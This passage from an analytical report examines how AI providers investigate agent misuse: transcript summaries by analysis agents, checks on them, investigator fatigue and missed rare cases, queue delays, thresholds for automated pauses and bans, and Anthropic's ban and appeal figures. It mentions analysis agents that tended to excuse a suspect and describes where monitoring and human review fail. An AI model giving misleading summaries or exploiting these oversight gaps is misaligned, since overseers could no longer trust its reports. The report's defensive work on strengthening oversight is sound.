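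People already had the crucial fact by the end of June, so faster reading would not have prevented this. They needed to realise that cooperating agents were a different kind of threat from a single agent breaking a rule. An AI summary that listed the message board as one item among dozens might not have helped. OpenAI has since tested an automated review system on some of the transcripts and found it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. But the company chose those transcripts knowing they contained an attack, so the result does not show how many false alarms the system would raise on ordinary work.

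### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

METR investigated one incident in depth, while Guru and colleagues compared 832 banned accounts using a summary of each. The summaries yielded 13,873 observations of attack techniques, about 17 per account.

Summaries let investigators compare hundreds of actors, but if a summary leaves out a technique, investigators can find it only by going back to the transcripts. The study includes no information on whether people or models wrote the summaries, and no comparison of the summaries with the original transcripts.

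Such a comparison matters most for rare techniques. The study's strongest marker of a high-risk actor is lateral movement, in which an attacker moves from one compromised machine to others. It appeared in only 54 accounts, which had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. If summaries wrongly mentioned lateral movement in 1% of the other accounts, about eight of the 54 would be mistakes. Missed cases would make the count too low.

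Guru and colleagues tested their scoring by removing technical skill from the formula. The six highest-risk actors stayed in the same order, and the overall ranking barely changed. This is reassuring about the formula, but the test used the same summaries, so it could not reveal mistakes in them.

The study also found that the share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. A change in how Anthropic wrote the summaries could also contribute, because a more detailed summary gives the scoring system more to find. Anthropic could test this by re-summarising a random sample of older accounts with the newer method.

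### Checks that would catch these mistakes

The mistakes in METR's inquiry suggest several checks, some of which need little human time. The easiest is to make every analysis agent report how many transcripts and entries it read. Software can compare those counts with the totals for the full collection, which should catch an incomplete chart before anyone draws conclusions from it.

Analysis agents should also support each factual claim with an exact quotation and its location in the transcript. Software can then confirm that the words appear there, and a person can open the passage with one click. METR's investigators sometimes lacked these references. In one case, they no longer knew which agent had written a passage they quoted, and they could not look it up after leaving OpenAI's offices.

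A genuine quotation can still mislead. For example, the summary of the malicious code change could have quoted the change's harmless-sounding description word for word. Investigators therefore need to see what the agent did just before and after the quoted passage, and the best evidence against the summary's conclusion. Transcript analysis can also correct simpler measures, such as success rates. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) increasingly uses both when it tests models, and its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that transcript analysis has helped guard against problems that would undermine AISI's claims about what models can do.

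#### Second readings

A second reader is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose that each reader misses a share m of harmful actions, and that ρ is the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss the same action is:

m² + ρm(1 − m)

Two readers who each miss 20% of cases together miss 4% if their errors are independent and 12% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. With a correlation of 1, the second reader adds nothing. The errors in METR's two readings of the malicious code change were probably highly correlated, since both analysis agents tended to excuse the suspect.

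To make the readings more independent, investigators can use models from different companies and hide the first reader's conclusions from the second. They can also give the readers different tasks. One could build the strongest case that the customer intended harm, while the other could look for an innocent explanation. A person could then compare the evidence each relied on.

Independent readings also allow a rough estimate of what both readers missed. If one finds a harmful actions, the other finds b, and c of them appear on both lists, the total is approximately:

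ab / c

Suppose one reader finds 60 harmful actions and the other finds 50, with 40 in common. Together they have found 70 different actions, and the estimated total is 75, so about five are still missing. If both readers tend to overlook the same actions, the real total is higher.

#### Planted test cases

Investigators can measure an analysis agent's recall by planting transcripts whose contents they already know. These could come from closed cases, with names and other details changed. The set should also include harmless transcripts that look suspicious, such as authorised security tests, to measure false alarms. If the analysis agent finds 18 of 20 planted attacks, its recall is probably between about 68% and 99%.

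The test cases have to be as hard as real ones, and should include some attacks spread across many transcripts. METR's timestamp test gave excellent results partly because it used the easiest parts of the transcripts. Investigators also need to keep planted test cases out of the real case files, so that nobody takes action against a customer because of a test.

The same approach would have exposed false matches in METR's coverage check. Investigators could add a few invented messages to the sample of 100. If the analysis agent matches an invented message to an agent, its other matches need more checking.

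Investigators need testing too, because their review is only useful if they notice the mistakes. A provider could put known errors into some practice summaries and see how many its investigators catch. Suppose 5% of real summaries contain a serious mistake and investigators catch 60% of the planted ones. If they do as well on real cases, about 2% of cases would still rest on a summary with a serious mistake.

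#### Random verification

The investigators mostly read passages that analysis agents had picked out, along with some chosen at random. Checking only the selected passages can show whether the highlights are accurate, but it reveals little about the rest of the report or what the analysis agents left out.

Investigators therefore need two random samples. The first comes from the report's claims. A thousand-page report with ten factual claims per page contains 10,000 claims. If investigators check 300 at random and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident, by the rule of three, that at most 1% of the claims are wrong, which could still mean 100 false claims. The second sample comes from transcripts in which the analysis agents found nothing, because checking the report's claims won't reveal attacks the agents missed.

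Checking 300 claims at 15 minutes each would take 75 hours. That is more than half of the about 144 hours that METR's three investigators had between them at OpenAI's offices, assuming eight-hour days. A small team could check a smaller random sample and give priority to claims that would change the outcome. In a misuse case, those are the claims that identify the actor, establish intent or justify a ban, and a person can usually check all of them against the original records.

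## Investigators' workload, errors and burnout

Checking even the most important claims takes time and attention, and investigators may be short of both. They have more cases than they can read, and must get through long, mostly uneventful transcripts and disturbing material. Their decisions can hurt someone either way. Almost all the research on these burdens comes from other jobs, such as cancer screening, computer security and content moderation.

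### What companies disclose

AI companies do not appear to publish how many misuse investigators they employ, how many cases each one handles or how long they stay. Olson (2026) suggests in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, but that rough estimate covers many jobs besides investigation.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. The page's January edition gives 1.45 million for the previous six months. The newer figure is about 63,000 bans a day. If each decision took 15 minutes, almost 2,000 people would have to work eight hours a day, seven days a week, to make them all, so software probably makes nearly all of them.

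The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to review the unfiltered chats. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. At 15 minutes each, those 92 transcripts would take 23 hours to read. The workload was manageable because the model had screened out nearly all the chats, but staff could not learn from the flagged transcripts what it had missed.

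OpenAI's investigations team also uses classifiers, clustering and agents to decide what people need to review. In a job advertisement for a *Technical Abuse Investigator*, OpenAI describes some of the team's processes as "highly manual" and asks for someone to automate or scale them.

### Why people miss rare cases

People who search for something rare often overlook it when it appears. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts.

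Experts show a similar pattern at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. The setting differed as well as the proportion of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But the radiologists did worse when they believed real patients depended on them, which suggests that high stakes do not prevent these mistakes.

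Psychologists separate two possible causes. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well someone can tell targets from everything else. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence they want before they report a target. If H is the share of targets a person reports, F is the share of harmless cases they wrongly report, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve, then:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

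The radiologists' false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but the difference could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the figures give a criterion of about 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the laboratory, so the radiologists required more evidence in the clinic, where cancer was rare. Their sensitivity was also lower in the clinic, about 1.4 compared with 1.8.

Across many experiments, making targets rare changes people's criterion much more consistently than their sensitivity. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, rarity moved the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Professionals were affected about as much as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be too high. Few of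 the experiments used targets rarer than 1%.

An investigator's queue can easily be that sparse. At the invented provider from earlier sections, about 0.9% of flagged runs are harmful. If investigators missed 30% of the 90 harmful runs in the queue each day, they would find 63. The monitor alone has 90% recall, but the monitor and investigators together would have 63%.

Particular kinds of misuse would be rarer still. If the provider's 90 harmful runs fell evenly into ten kinds, each would make up about 0.09% of the queue. Mitroff and Biggs studied how rarity affects detection in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, which analysed millions of searches for illegal items in a game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most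 Likely to Be Missed*.

The effect probably runs in the same direction for investigators, but its size may differ. An investigator reads text for several minutes and can look up other records, while most participants in the experiments glanced at an image. Rarity also mattered in an experiment with text, in which people handled 300 emails and attacks were more likely to succeed when only 1% of the messages contained one.

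Some misses may also be easy to correct. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses came from answering too quickly, and that people could correct them when given the chance. That chance seems to help mainly in simple searches. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite evidence that it does not remove the effect in harder ones.

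Rarity can also cause the opposite mistake. When people sort ambiguous examples without learning whether they were right, they may widen a category as clear examples become scarce. An investigator who seldom sees a real attack might start to treat an ordinary security test as one. Caruso and colleagues describe this widening as well established in sorting tasks but not in visual search, and reviewing a queue involves some of both.

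### Long transcripts and wandering attention

Early research on sustained attention found that people watching for signals miss a larger share of them when they are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those studies disappeared after a moment, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A transcript also stays on the screen, so an investigator can reread what they missed, but only if they notice that their attention lapsed.

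In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times each. The T appeared in 10% of searches for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. Their answers accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare. The researchers did not control when people's minds wandered, so the study is weaker evidence that mind wandering causes misses than that the two are associated. They think rarity probably also had some direct effect.

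Investigators who spend all day clearing false alarms have less varied work, and less reason to stay alert, than those who follow an actor from account to account. At 22 seconds per action, they need about an hour to read a run of 160 actions, and the decisive step may be a single command.

### Alert fatigue and burnout

Security analysts, who review alerts about possible intrusions, resemble misuse investigators more closely than radiologists do. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention and care that comes from handling too many alerts, most of them false. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes how analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alert, skimming by severity and relying too heavily on the scores their tools assign. An attacker who knows these habits can avoid detection by triggering only alerts that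 analysts are likely to ignore.

Surveys of burnout are small. *Cyber Exodus* (2026) cites one by Arora and Hastings in which 44% of 50 security practitioners reported severe work-related stress and burnout. Even if those 50 were a random sample, the true share could be from about 31% to 58%. Respondents most often blamed the nature of the work, unsupportive cultures and unrealistic expectations. Another study found that the unpredictable timing of security incidents was a leading source of stress for the staff who respond to them. Misuse investigators probably face this too, since attackers' agents can work through the night.

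False alarms may not be the main problem in every team. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) cites several studies that link burnout to workload, weak management support and false alarms. But it also cites a study by Kokulu and colleagues in which practitioners did not regard false alarms as a primary issue. They were more troubled by mismatches within the organisation, such as managers focusing on metrics while analysts needed usable tools. A provider that improved its monitor but kept unrealistic targets might still wear out its staff.

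### Disturbing material and grave decisions

The best evidence on the effects of viewing disturbing material comes from content moderators, who review posts that may break a platform's rules. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of about 200 moderators at an international company. Of those surveyed, 24.4% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and about a third scored at or above a level associated with clinical depression. An earlier anonymous survey found higher rates, 34.6% and 47.6% respectively, possibly because distressed moderators were more willing to answer it.

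Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Those who saw it less often scored about the same as the weekly or monthly group. The survey measured distress only once and did not include people in other jobs for comparison, so it cannot show how much distress the work caused. Half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said the change had improved their wellbeing.

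Much misuse investigation involves code, stolen data or scam messages, which are unlikely to disturb people in the same way. Some investigators see far more disturbing material than others. OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator* (2026), for example, advertises a post that specialises in child safety. Investigators may also spend much longer on a case than moderators, who often have 10 to 30 seconds per decision. Red-teaming, in which people deliberately provoke a model into producing harmful content, may be the closest job with any published discussion of mental health. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes how four of Meta's red-teamers asked a hacker convention in 2024 to "be kind to your red teams!"

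Of the four burdens, responsibility for grave decisions has the weakest evidence. Research on incident responders links burnout to improvisation and emotional labour, but it does not isolate the effect of knowing that a mistake could ruin someone's business or let an attack continue. A provider can reduce this burden by deciding in advance how much evidence justifies action, so that investigators don't each have to choose a threshold and answer for it alone. For instance, if a missed attack is nine times as harmful as a needless escalation, an investigator should escalate any case with more than a 10% chance of being a real attack.

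### Why a busy queue slows down so sharply

Even a fast and careful investigator will keep cases waiting if they have no spare time. The simplest model has one investigator, cases that arrive at random and review times that vary widely around an average of s. If the investigator is busy for a share ρ of the time, called utilisation, the average wait before a review begins is:

W = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

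For 15-minute reviews, the formula gives:

| Utilisation | Cases arriving per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 | 1 hour |
| 90% | 3.6 | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 95% | 3.8 | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 99% | 3.96 | 24 hours 45 minutes |

Raising an investigator's workload from 80% to 95% of capacity takes only 19% more cases but makes the average wait 4.75 times as long. At 80%, an investigator would on average reach a three-hour theft like the one in the ShinyHunters case while it was still going on. At 95%, the theft would usually be over. At 100%, the backlog grows without limit, because the investigator has no spare time to catch up after a busy hour.

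Sharing a queue shortens waits a great deal. If 20 investigators take cases from one queue, the average wait at 95% utilisation is about 11 minutes. Specialists who are the only people qualified to handle, say, biological misuse don't have this advantage, so they need more spare capacity. The 315 reviewers in the earlier example would be fully occupied from the start. The provider would need about 394 to keep utilisation at 80%.

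### What automation leaves for people

Automating easy cases reduces investigators' caseload by more than it reduces their working time. Suppose an investigator handles 32 cases in an eight-hour day. Twenty-four are easy and take eight minutes each, and eight are hard and take 36 minutes each. Automating the easy ones would remove 75% of the cases but only 40% of the work.

The remaining work is also harder. If the provider fills the free time with more hard cases, the investigator does about 13 a day instead of eight. If a quarter of hard cases are disturbing, the investigator sees more than three of those a day instead of two. Keeping the old target of 32 cases a day would require 19 hours of work.

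Automation can also make harmful runs rarer in the queue. If software banned the accounts behind the 60 most obvious of the provider's 90 flagged attacks and left the false alarms, only 0.3% of the remaining flagged runs would be harmful, and those would be the least obvious ones. Automatically clearing harmless cases is better. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) proposes using a language model to filter queues of mostly harmless material. Investigators would then see a higher proportion of real misuse, which should help them recognise it but would also expose them to disturbing material more often.

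### Evidence for the remedies

Planting known cases has the best experimental support for reducing misses. Chen and Howe describe an earlier experiment by Wolfe's group in which people searched 1,000 images, 2% of which contained a target. Ten short bursts of images, in which half the images had targets and people received feedback, brought the miss rate down to the level seen when targets were common, but false alarms rose.

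The planted cases have to resemble the real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered known targets among ordinary searches in four experiments, reported in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In the last experiment, detection of the kind of target they planted most often rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the kind they planted less often rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance. An investigator who practises on phishing cases may therefore get no better at noticing a new kind of data theft.

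Airports already project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags, and this has raised detection rates, according to research that Becker and colleagues cite, though the detailed performance data are classified. Bringing the invented provider's queue up to 10% harmful cases would require about 1,020 planted cases a day, which would take staff 255 hours to read. Planting fewer cases would still show how much staff miss, even if it did little to improve their detection.

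The evidence for second readers is mixed. Wolfe's group found that two searchers tended to miss the same targets, although a later study found that a second reader helped. Chen and Howe compared two readers with one reader who also saw many planted targets, at a similar workload. The planted targets led to more correct detections and more false alarms, but did not clearly improve sensitivity.

The mammography results suggest why a second reader may not help. Of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the laboratory. Experts could see those cancers when they expected to find some, so a second person reading the same queue, in which misuse is rare, might well miss the same cases as the first. A second reader should be more useful for a smaller set of cases in which misuse is more common, such as those where the first reader and a language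 model disagree.

Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every search whether they were right made them more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Summaries after a block of searches had no reliable effect, but that finding comes from one publication. Investigators would probably learn more from periodic reviews of confirmed misses and wrongful bans than from a message after every correct clearance. The provider also seldom knows immediately whether a clearance was correct.

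The queue formula and the link between workload and burnout both support caseload limits, but the studies here do not test them. A limit protects investigators but does not reduce the number of cases that arrive, so managers have to decide which cases to leave unread. The evidence for rotation is also indirect. Moderators exposed to disturbing content weekly were no more distressed than those exposed less often, which suggests that spreading disturbing cases across a team could help. But rotation exposes more people to these cases and moves experienced specialists away from the ones they know best.

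Some direct evidence supports reducing exposure to graphic images. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, cite studies in which blurring and filters reduced negative feelings without slowing the work. Showing moderators pleasant pictures during breaks was less successful, and experienced moderators reported more stress. Software could blur images and hide graphic passages in transcripts until an investigator chooses to open them.

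Savio and colleagues also followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs, which offered them resilience training during paid hours. Secondary trauma, or distress from exposure to other people's suffering, did not change significantly. Burnout rose slightly, from 16.9 to 18.0 on a scale from 10 to 50, among the 131 people who completed all three surveys. TaskUs ran both the training and the study. The study had no comparison group, and more than half the participants did not complete the final survey, some of whom may have left because of distress. The results therefore can't establish whether the training protected moderators or had no effect.

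There is modest evidence that counselling helps. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used wellbeing services had less secondary trauma than those who did not, but did not differ significantly in general distress or wellbeing. About 61% said the services made them feel valued or heard. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were more distressed, so it would be sensible to keep counselling records from managers. However, distress may also make people worry more about confidentiality.

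### Hiring or fewer false alarms

Hiring more reviewers brings diminishing returns. *HateDay* (2024) estimates that if people reviewed the 1% of Twitter posts that a model rated most suspicious, they would catch 20–40% of the hate speech in most languages and countries. Reviewing 10% would catch 70–90%, so ten times the work finds perhaps two to four times as much. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) finds that reported staffing is too low to remove a high share of hate speech, but that AI-guided review could prevent most engagement with it for less than the maximum regulatory fines. These exact figures do not carry over to agents, because hate speech is probably far more common than serious agent misuse and a post takes only seconds to read.

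At the invented provider, doubling the staff or halving the false alarms would roughly halve each investigator's caseload. Doubling the staff would leave the share of harmful cases at 0.9%, but halving the false alarms would raise it to about 1.8%, which may also help investigators notice the real cases.

This can justify using a monitor that catches slightly fewer harmful runs. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the provider's false alarms to 1,000 a day but lowers the monitor's recall from 90% to 80%. Harmful runs now make up about 7% of the queue. If investigators miss 20% of the harmful runs in the queue instead of 30%, they find 64 a day, compared with 63 before, and read about a tenth as many cases. The drop from 30% to 20% is an assumption, which a provider could test with planted cases. The provider may still need to hire, because a better monitor does not provide cover for a lone specialist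 or give investigators time to read unflagged runs.

### Signs of rubber-stamping

Overloaded investigators can keep a queue empty by approving whatever the software recommends. At 20 seconds per case, which is typical of content moderation, seven people could clear all 10,090 of the provider's daily flags, but they would have time to read only about 80 words per case.

Time per case is a useful warning sign, especially when compared with the length of the run. If runs grow from 40 to 160 actions and the typical review still takes 15 minutes, investigators are either using better tools or reading less. Records of which passages they opened can help show which. A provider can also check whether decisions become faster and more uniform towards the end of a shift.

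The rate of disagreement with the software is harder to interpret. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, k the share of wrong ones that investigators reverse, and w the share of correct ones that they reverse by mistake. The disagreement rate is then:

D = ek + (1 − e)w

If the software is known to make mistakes, it is suspicious when investigators almost never reverse its recommendations, but a normal reversal rate does not prove that they are checking them. For example, if 5% of recommendations are wrong, and investigators reverse 60% of the wrong ones and 1% of the correct ones, they reverse about 4% overall. Someone who reversed 4% at random would have the same rate but catch only about 4% of the mistakes.

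A provider can measure k by planting mistakes, as it can with AI summaries. It can also hide the software's verdict from investigators in a random sample of cases. If they disagree with the verdict in 8% of those cases but only 2% of the others, seeing it changes their decisions in about 6% of cases. Some of those changes may be improvements, so a second person needs to examine a sample of them.

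Managers can also ruin these measures by turning them into targets. If investigators have to spend at least ten minutes on each case, some will leave the transcript open while they do something else. If they have to disagree 4% of the time, they can pick cases to reverse just to meet the quota. Planted mistakes are harder to game because investigators don't know which cases contain them. But investigators can resent a test that adds to a full queue, so the provider needs to count the planted cases as part of the caseload.

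## Which enforcement steps can be automated

Investigators with a full queue may not reach a flagged run for hours, and a fast attack can be over by then. Software can act within seconds, but some of the customers it acts against will be innocent. The harm to them depends on the penalty. A refused request may delay someone by a minute, while a ban can close a business. Providers therefore have to decide, for each penalty, whether software may impose it before a person reviews the case.

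### From refusing a request to banning an organisation

The mildest penalty is to refuse one request. A chatbot user can usually rephrase it and carry on, but if the model refuses step 91 of an agent's 100-step task, the user may have to redo the first 90. Switching to a weaker model lets the work continue, though the results may be worse.

Pausing a run keeps the work done so far, and the agent can resume if a person clears it. But a paused agent may miss a deadline or leave a job half finished, for example with only some of a database's records moved. Slowing the agent down is less disruptive. If it takes one action a minute instead of one a second, a reviewer has 60 times as long to step in before it does the same amount of work.

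Suspending an API key stops every agent that uses it. This works well against a thief, but a business like the freight company could lose all its agents because of one hijacked run.

Banning an account also cuts the customer off from saved work. Anthropic lets banned users export their data, but may limit the export depending on the violation. It also warns users whose prompts appear to break its rules. For API customers, these warnings depend on how much prohibited activity occurs across the whole account, so a business may have to work out for itself which of its agents caused a warning.

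The most severe penalty is to ban an organisation, which punishes people who had nothing to do with the flagged activity. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an unverified post by the forum user alpinisme, describes how about 70 people at an agricultural technology company lost access to Claude at the same time. The emails invited each person to appeal individually, so the author at first assumed the ban was personal. According to the post, even the company's administrators received no warning. Anthropic can also put an organisation on hold because of unusual activity. Its members then keep their own accounts, and any of them can request a review.

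### When to act before a person has looked

A provider can use a simple rule to decide how confident it should be in a flag before letting software act on it. Let p be the probability that the flag is right, W the harm from penalizing an innocent customer, and D the harm prevented by acting at once instead of waiting for a person.

Acting at once costs (1 − p)W on average, because the flag is wrong with probability 1 − p. Waiting costs pD. Acting at once is therefore better when:

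p > W / (W + D)

The table applies this rule to invented costs, with D at $5,000:

| Penalty | Cost to an innocent customer | Confidence needed to act at once |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse one request | $1 | 0.02% |
| Switch to a weaker model | $5 | 0.1% |
| Pause a run | $50 | 1% |
| Suspend a key | $2,000 | 29% |
| Ban an account | $200,000 | 98% |
| Ban an organisation | $2 million | 99.8% |

The $200,000 figure assumes a ban on a business that depends on its account. A person who uses Claude as a hobby might lose much less, and someone who opened an account ten minutes ago has almost nothing to lose. If a mistaken ban costs that new user $20 and a quick ban prevents $100 of harm, software needs only 17% confidence that the account is being misused to justify a ban. Automatic bans can therefore make sense against thousands of newly registered fake accounts but not against an established customer.

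The hypothetical provider from earlier sections flags about 10,090 runs a day, 90 of which are harmful. If software paused all of them, it would prevent $450,000 of harm and cost innocent customers $500,000. The monitor's precision is 0.9%, just below the 1% needed to justify a pause. If the higher-scoring half contained, say, 80 of the harmful runs, pausing only that half would be worthwhile, because it would prevent $400,000 of harm and cost innocent customers about $248,000.

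A provider cannot apply the rule without knowing how often its monitor is right. People can measure this by reviewing a random sample of flags at each score, since a score of 9 out of 10 does not mean a 90% chance of misuse. Before letting software ban established businesses, they would need to review about 120 such flags and find no mistakes. They could then be 95% sure that the error rate was within the rule's 2.4% limit. For bans on organisations, they would need to review about 1,200.

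Milder penalties also reduce the need for severe ones. Suppose pausing the run prevents $4,500 of the $5,000 in harm. Banning the account at once would prevent only another $500, so if a mistaken ban costs $200,000, the confidence needed to justify a ban rises from 98% to 99.75%. For an established customer, it is nearly always better for software to pause the run and for a person to decide about the ban.

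### Attacks that take hours

D includes only the harm that happens while the provider waits. If the damage in the three-hour ShinyHunters attack had built up steadily, software that stopped the attack after ten minutes would have prevented 94% of it. A person who started an hour into the attack and took 15 minutes to decide would have prevented 58%.

Much of the damage in a real break-in may come near the end, which would give a human investigator a better chance of stopping it. But the time to prevent harm can also run out in far less than three hours, sometimes within ten messages.

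Waiting matters less in a slow campaign, even if the total harm is large. The activist who used stolen keys against European political parties kept going for a month, so if investigators had taken an extra day to decide, they would have let through about 3% of the campaign. Using that day to find the other stolen keys would probably have made up for the delay.

A pause also becomes more expensive the longer it lasts. Suppose that an innocent customer loses $50 for every hour of a pause, and that a real attack would do $5,000 of damage spread evenly over three hours:

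| Wait for a person | Cost to an innocent customer | Harm prevented | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $50 | $1,667 | 2.9% |
| 3 hours | $150 | $5,000 | 2.9% |
| 24 hours 45 minutes | $1,238 | $5,000 | 20% |

For the first three hours of a pause, both losses grow together and the threshold stays the same. After that, the attack would have ended anyway, but the customer keeps losing money. The longest wait in the table occurs when a single investigator is busy 99% of the time. Automatic pauses therefore can't make up for too few staff, because someone has to be free to lift them. A provider could let each pause expire unless a person extends it, but a patient attacker would wait for it to expire.

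### Harms that money does not capture

The rule works least well for the most harmful misuse. If software flagged someone for possibly making a biological weapon, D might be $1 billion or more. The rule would then require only 0.02% confidence for a ban costing $200,000, so a provider following it could ban nearly 5,000 innocent people for every attacker. Many of them would be biologists, some perhaps working on vaccines. The figure for D is little more than a guess, and if it were $10 million, the threshold would be 2%.

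A provider can avoid relying on that guess by limiting what software may do. However large D is, the software could refuse the request or pause the run on weak evidence and leave any ban to a person. This gives up little protection as long as the pause holds and someone reviews it quickly.

Adding up costs also hides how they are spread. Needless pauses that cost 4,000 customers $50 each add up to the same amount as one wrongful ban that costs a business $200,000, but the customers can absorb a small loss more easily than one owner can absorb the loss of a livelihood. Mistakes may also fall repeatedly on the same people, such as security researchers whose ordinary work resembles hacking.

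The provider also bears very little of the loss from a wrongful ban. It might lose $200 in fees while a business customer loses $200,000. If the provider put its own loss into the formula, software could ban the account at 3.8% confidence instead of 98%. W therefore has to be the customer's loss, even though the provider may not know how large it is.

### Undisclosed downgrades in Claude Fable 5

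A penalty can do more harm if the user doesn't know about it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its 319-page system card, a document about the model's safety, disclosed that the system would silently switch some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. AI researchers and other users objected, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The day after the release, Anthropic promised to make every switch to Claude Opus 4.8 visible and to give API customers a reason for each refusal. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

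Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself rather than its secrecy. He argued that, to slow AI development, the lab with the best model should stop using it for its own frontier research and give everyone else access. Anthropic kept the restriction, saying that its terms forbid customers to build competing AI systems with Claude and that it did not want foreign adversaries to erode the US lead in advanced chips. It also said that the safeguards did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine learning work.

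Keeping a penalty secret has one practical advantage for a provider. Someone who sees a refusal can rewrite the request until it gets through, but may not notice a slightly worse answer. However, honest users can't appeal against a penalty they don't know about, and a researcher comparing models might publish results from the wrong model. The provider also loses complaints, which are one of the ways it finds out about false alarms.

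Silent downgrades are even worse for agents, because there may be nobody watching. An agent working overnight might write half a program with one model and half with another, and its owner would find out only if the log recorded the change. If the silent downgrade raised the cost of a mistake from $5 to $500, the confidence needed in the earlier example would rise from 0.1% to about 9%.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

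Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024, and the company has published figures for each half-year since:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
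| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months. Appeals grew by about the same factor, but reversals grew almost 25-fold. Software may have made more mistakes, or reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. Some appeals may also have concerned bans from the previous period, which could distort the comparison.

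#### Why 10.6% is not an error rate

The 10.6% covers only people who appealed. People who know they broke the rules may not bother, so mistakes are probably more common among appealed bans than among all bans. But many innocent users may not appeal either, and Anthropic may reject the appeals of some who do.

The bans that Anthropic reversed were about 0.37% of all its bans in that half-year. If a is the share of wrongly banned users who appeal and s is the share of their appeals that succeed, the share of bans that were mistakes is roughly:

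e = 0.37% / (a × s)

If half of wrongly banned users appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, about 0.9% of bans were mistakes, or 105,000 accounts. If only 5% appeal and half of those appeals succeed, the figure is about 15%, or 1.7 million accounts. Anthropic's published numbers fit both cases equally well. Both estimates also assume that Anthropic reverses only mistaken bans, but it may give some users a second chance.

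An average would also hide large differences between kinds of account. Suppose that ten million of the 11.4 million bans were for fake accounts whose creators never appealed. The 42,000 reversals would then all come from the other 1.4 million bans, a reversal rate of 3%. A real customer would face a much higher risk of a wrongful ban than the overall figure implied.

Anthropic could measure its error rate by having people review a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed. At ten minutes each, 1,000 bans would take about 167 hours. If 20 turned out to be wrong, the true share of wrong bans would probably be between 1.2% and 3.1%.

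#### Bans for reasons other than misuse

The totals also include bans unrelated to harmful use. In August 2025, Anthropic described enforcement only against users who broke its Usage Policy. By January 2026, its description also covered violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. Anthropic may only have been describing its existing practice more fully. A wider definition is unlikely to explain the later jump, because bans only about doubled in the half-year when the new wording appeared.

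A customer can be banned because of their background instead of their behaviour. In October 2026, Claude users complained that Anthropic had blocked them after they passed identity checks with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia, and it lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban. But a passport shows nationality, not where someone lives, so if Anthropic treated a Russian passport as proof of location, it would also ban Russians who had moved to countries where Claude is available.

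#### How much of the work people do

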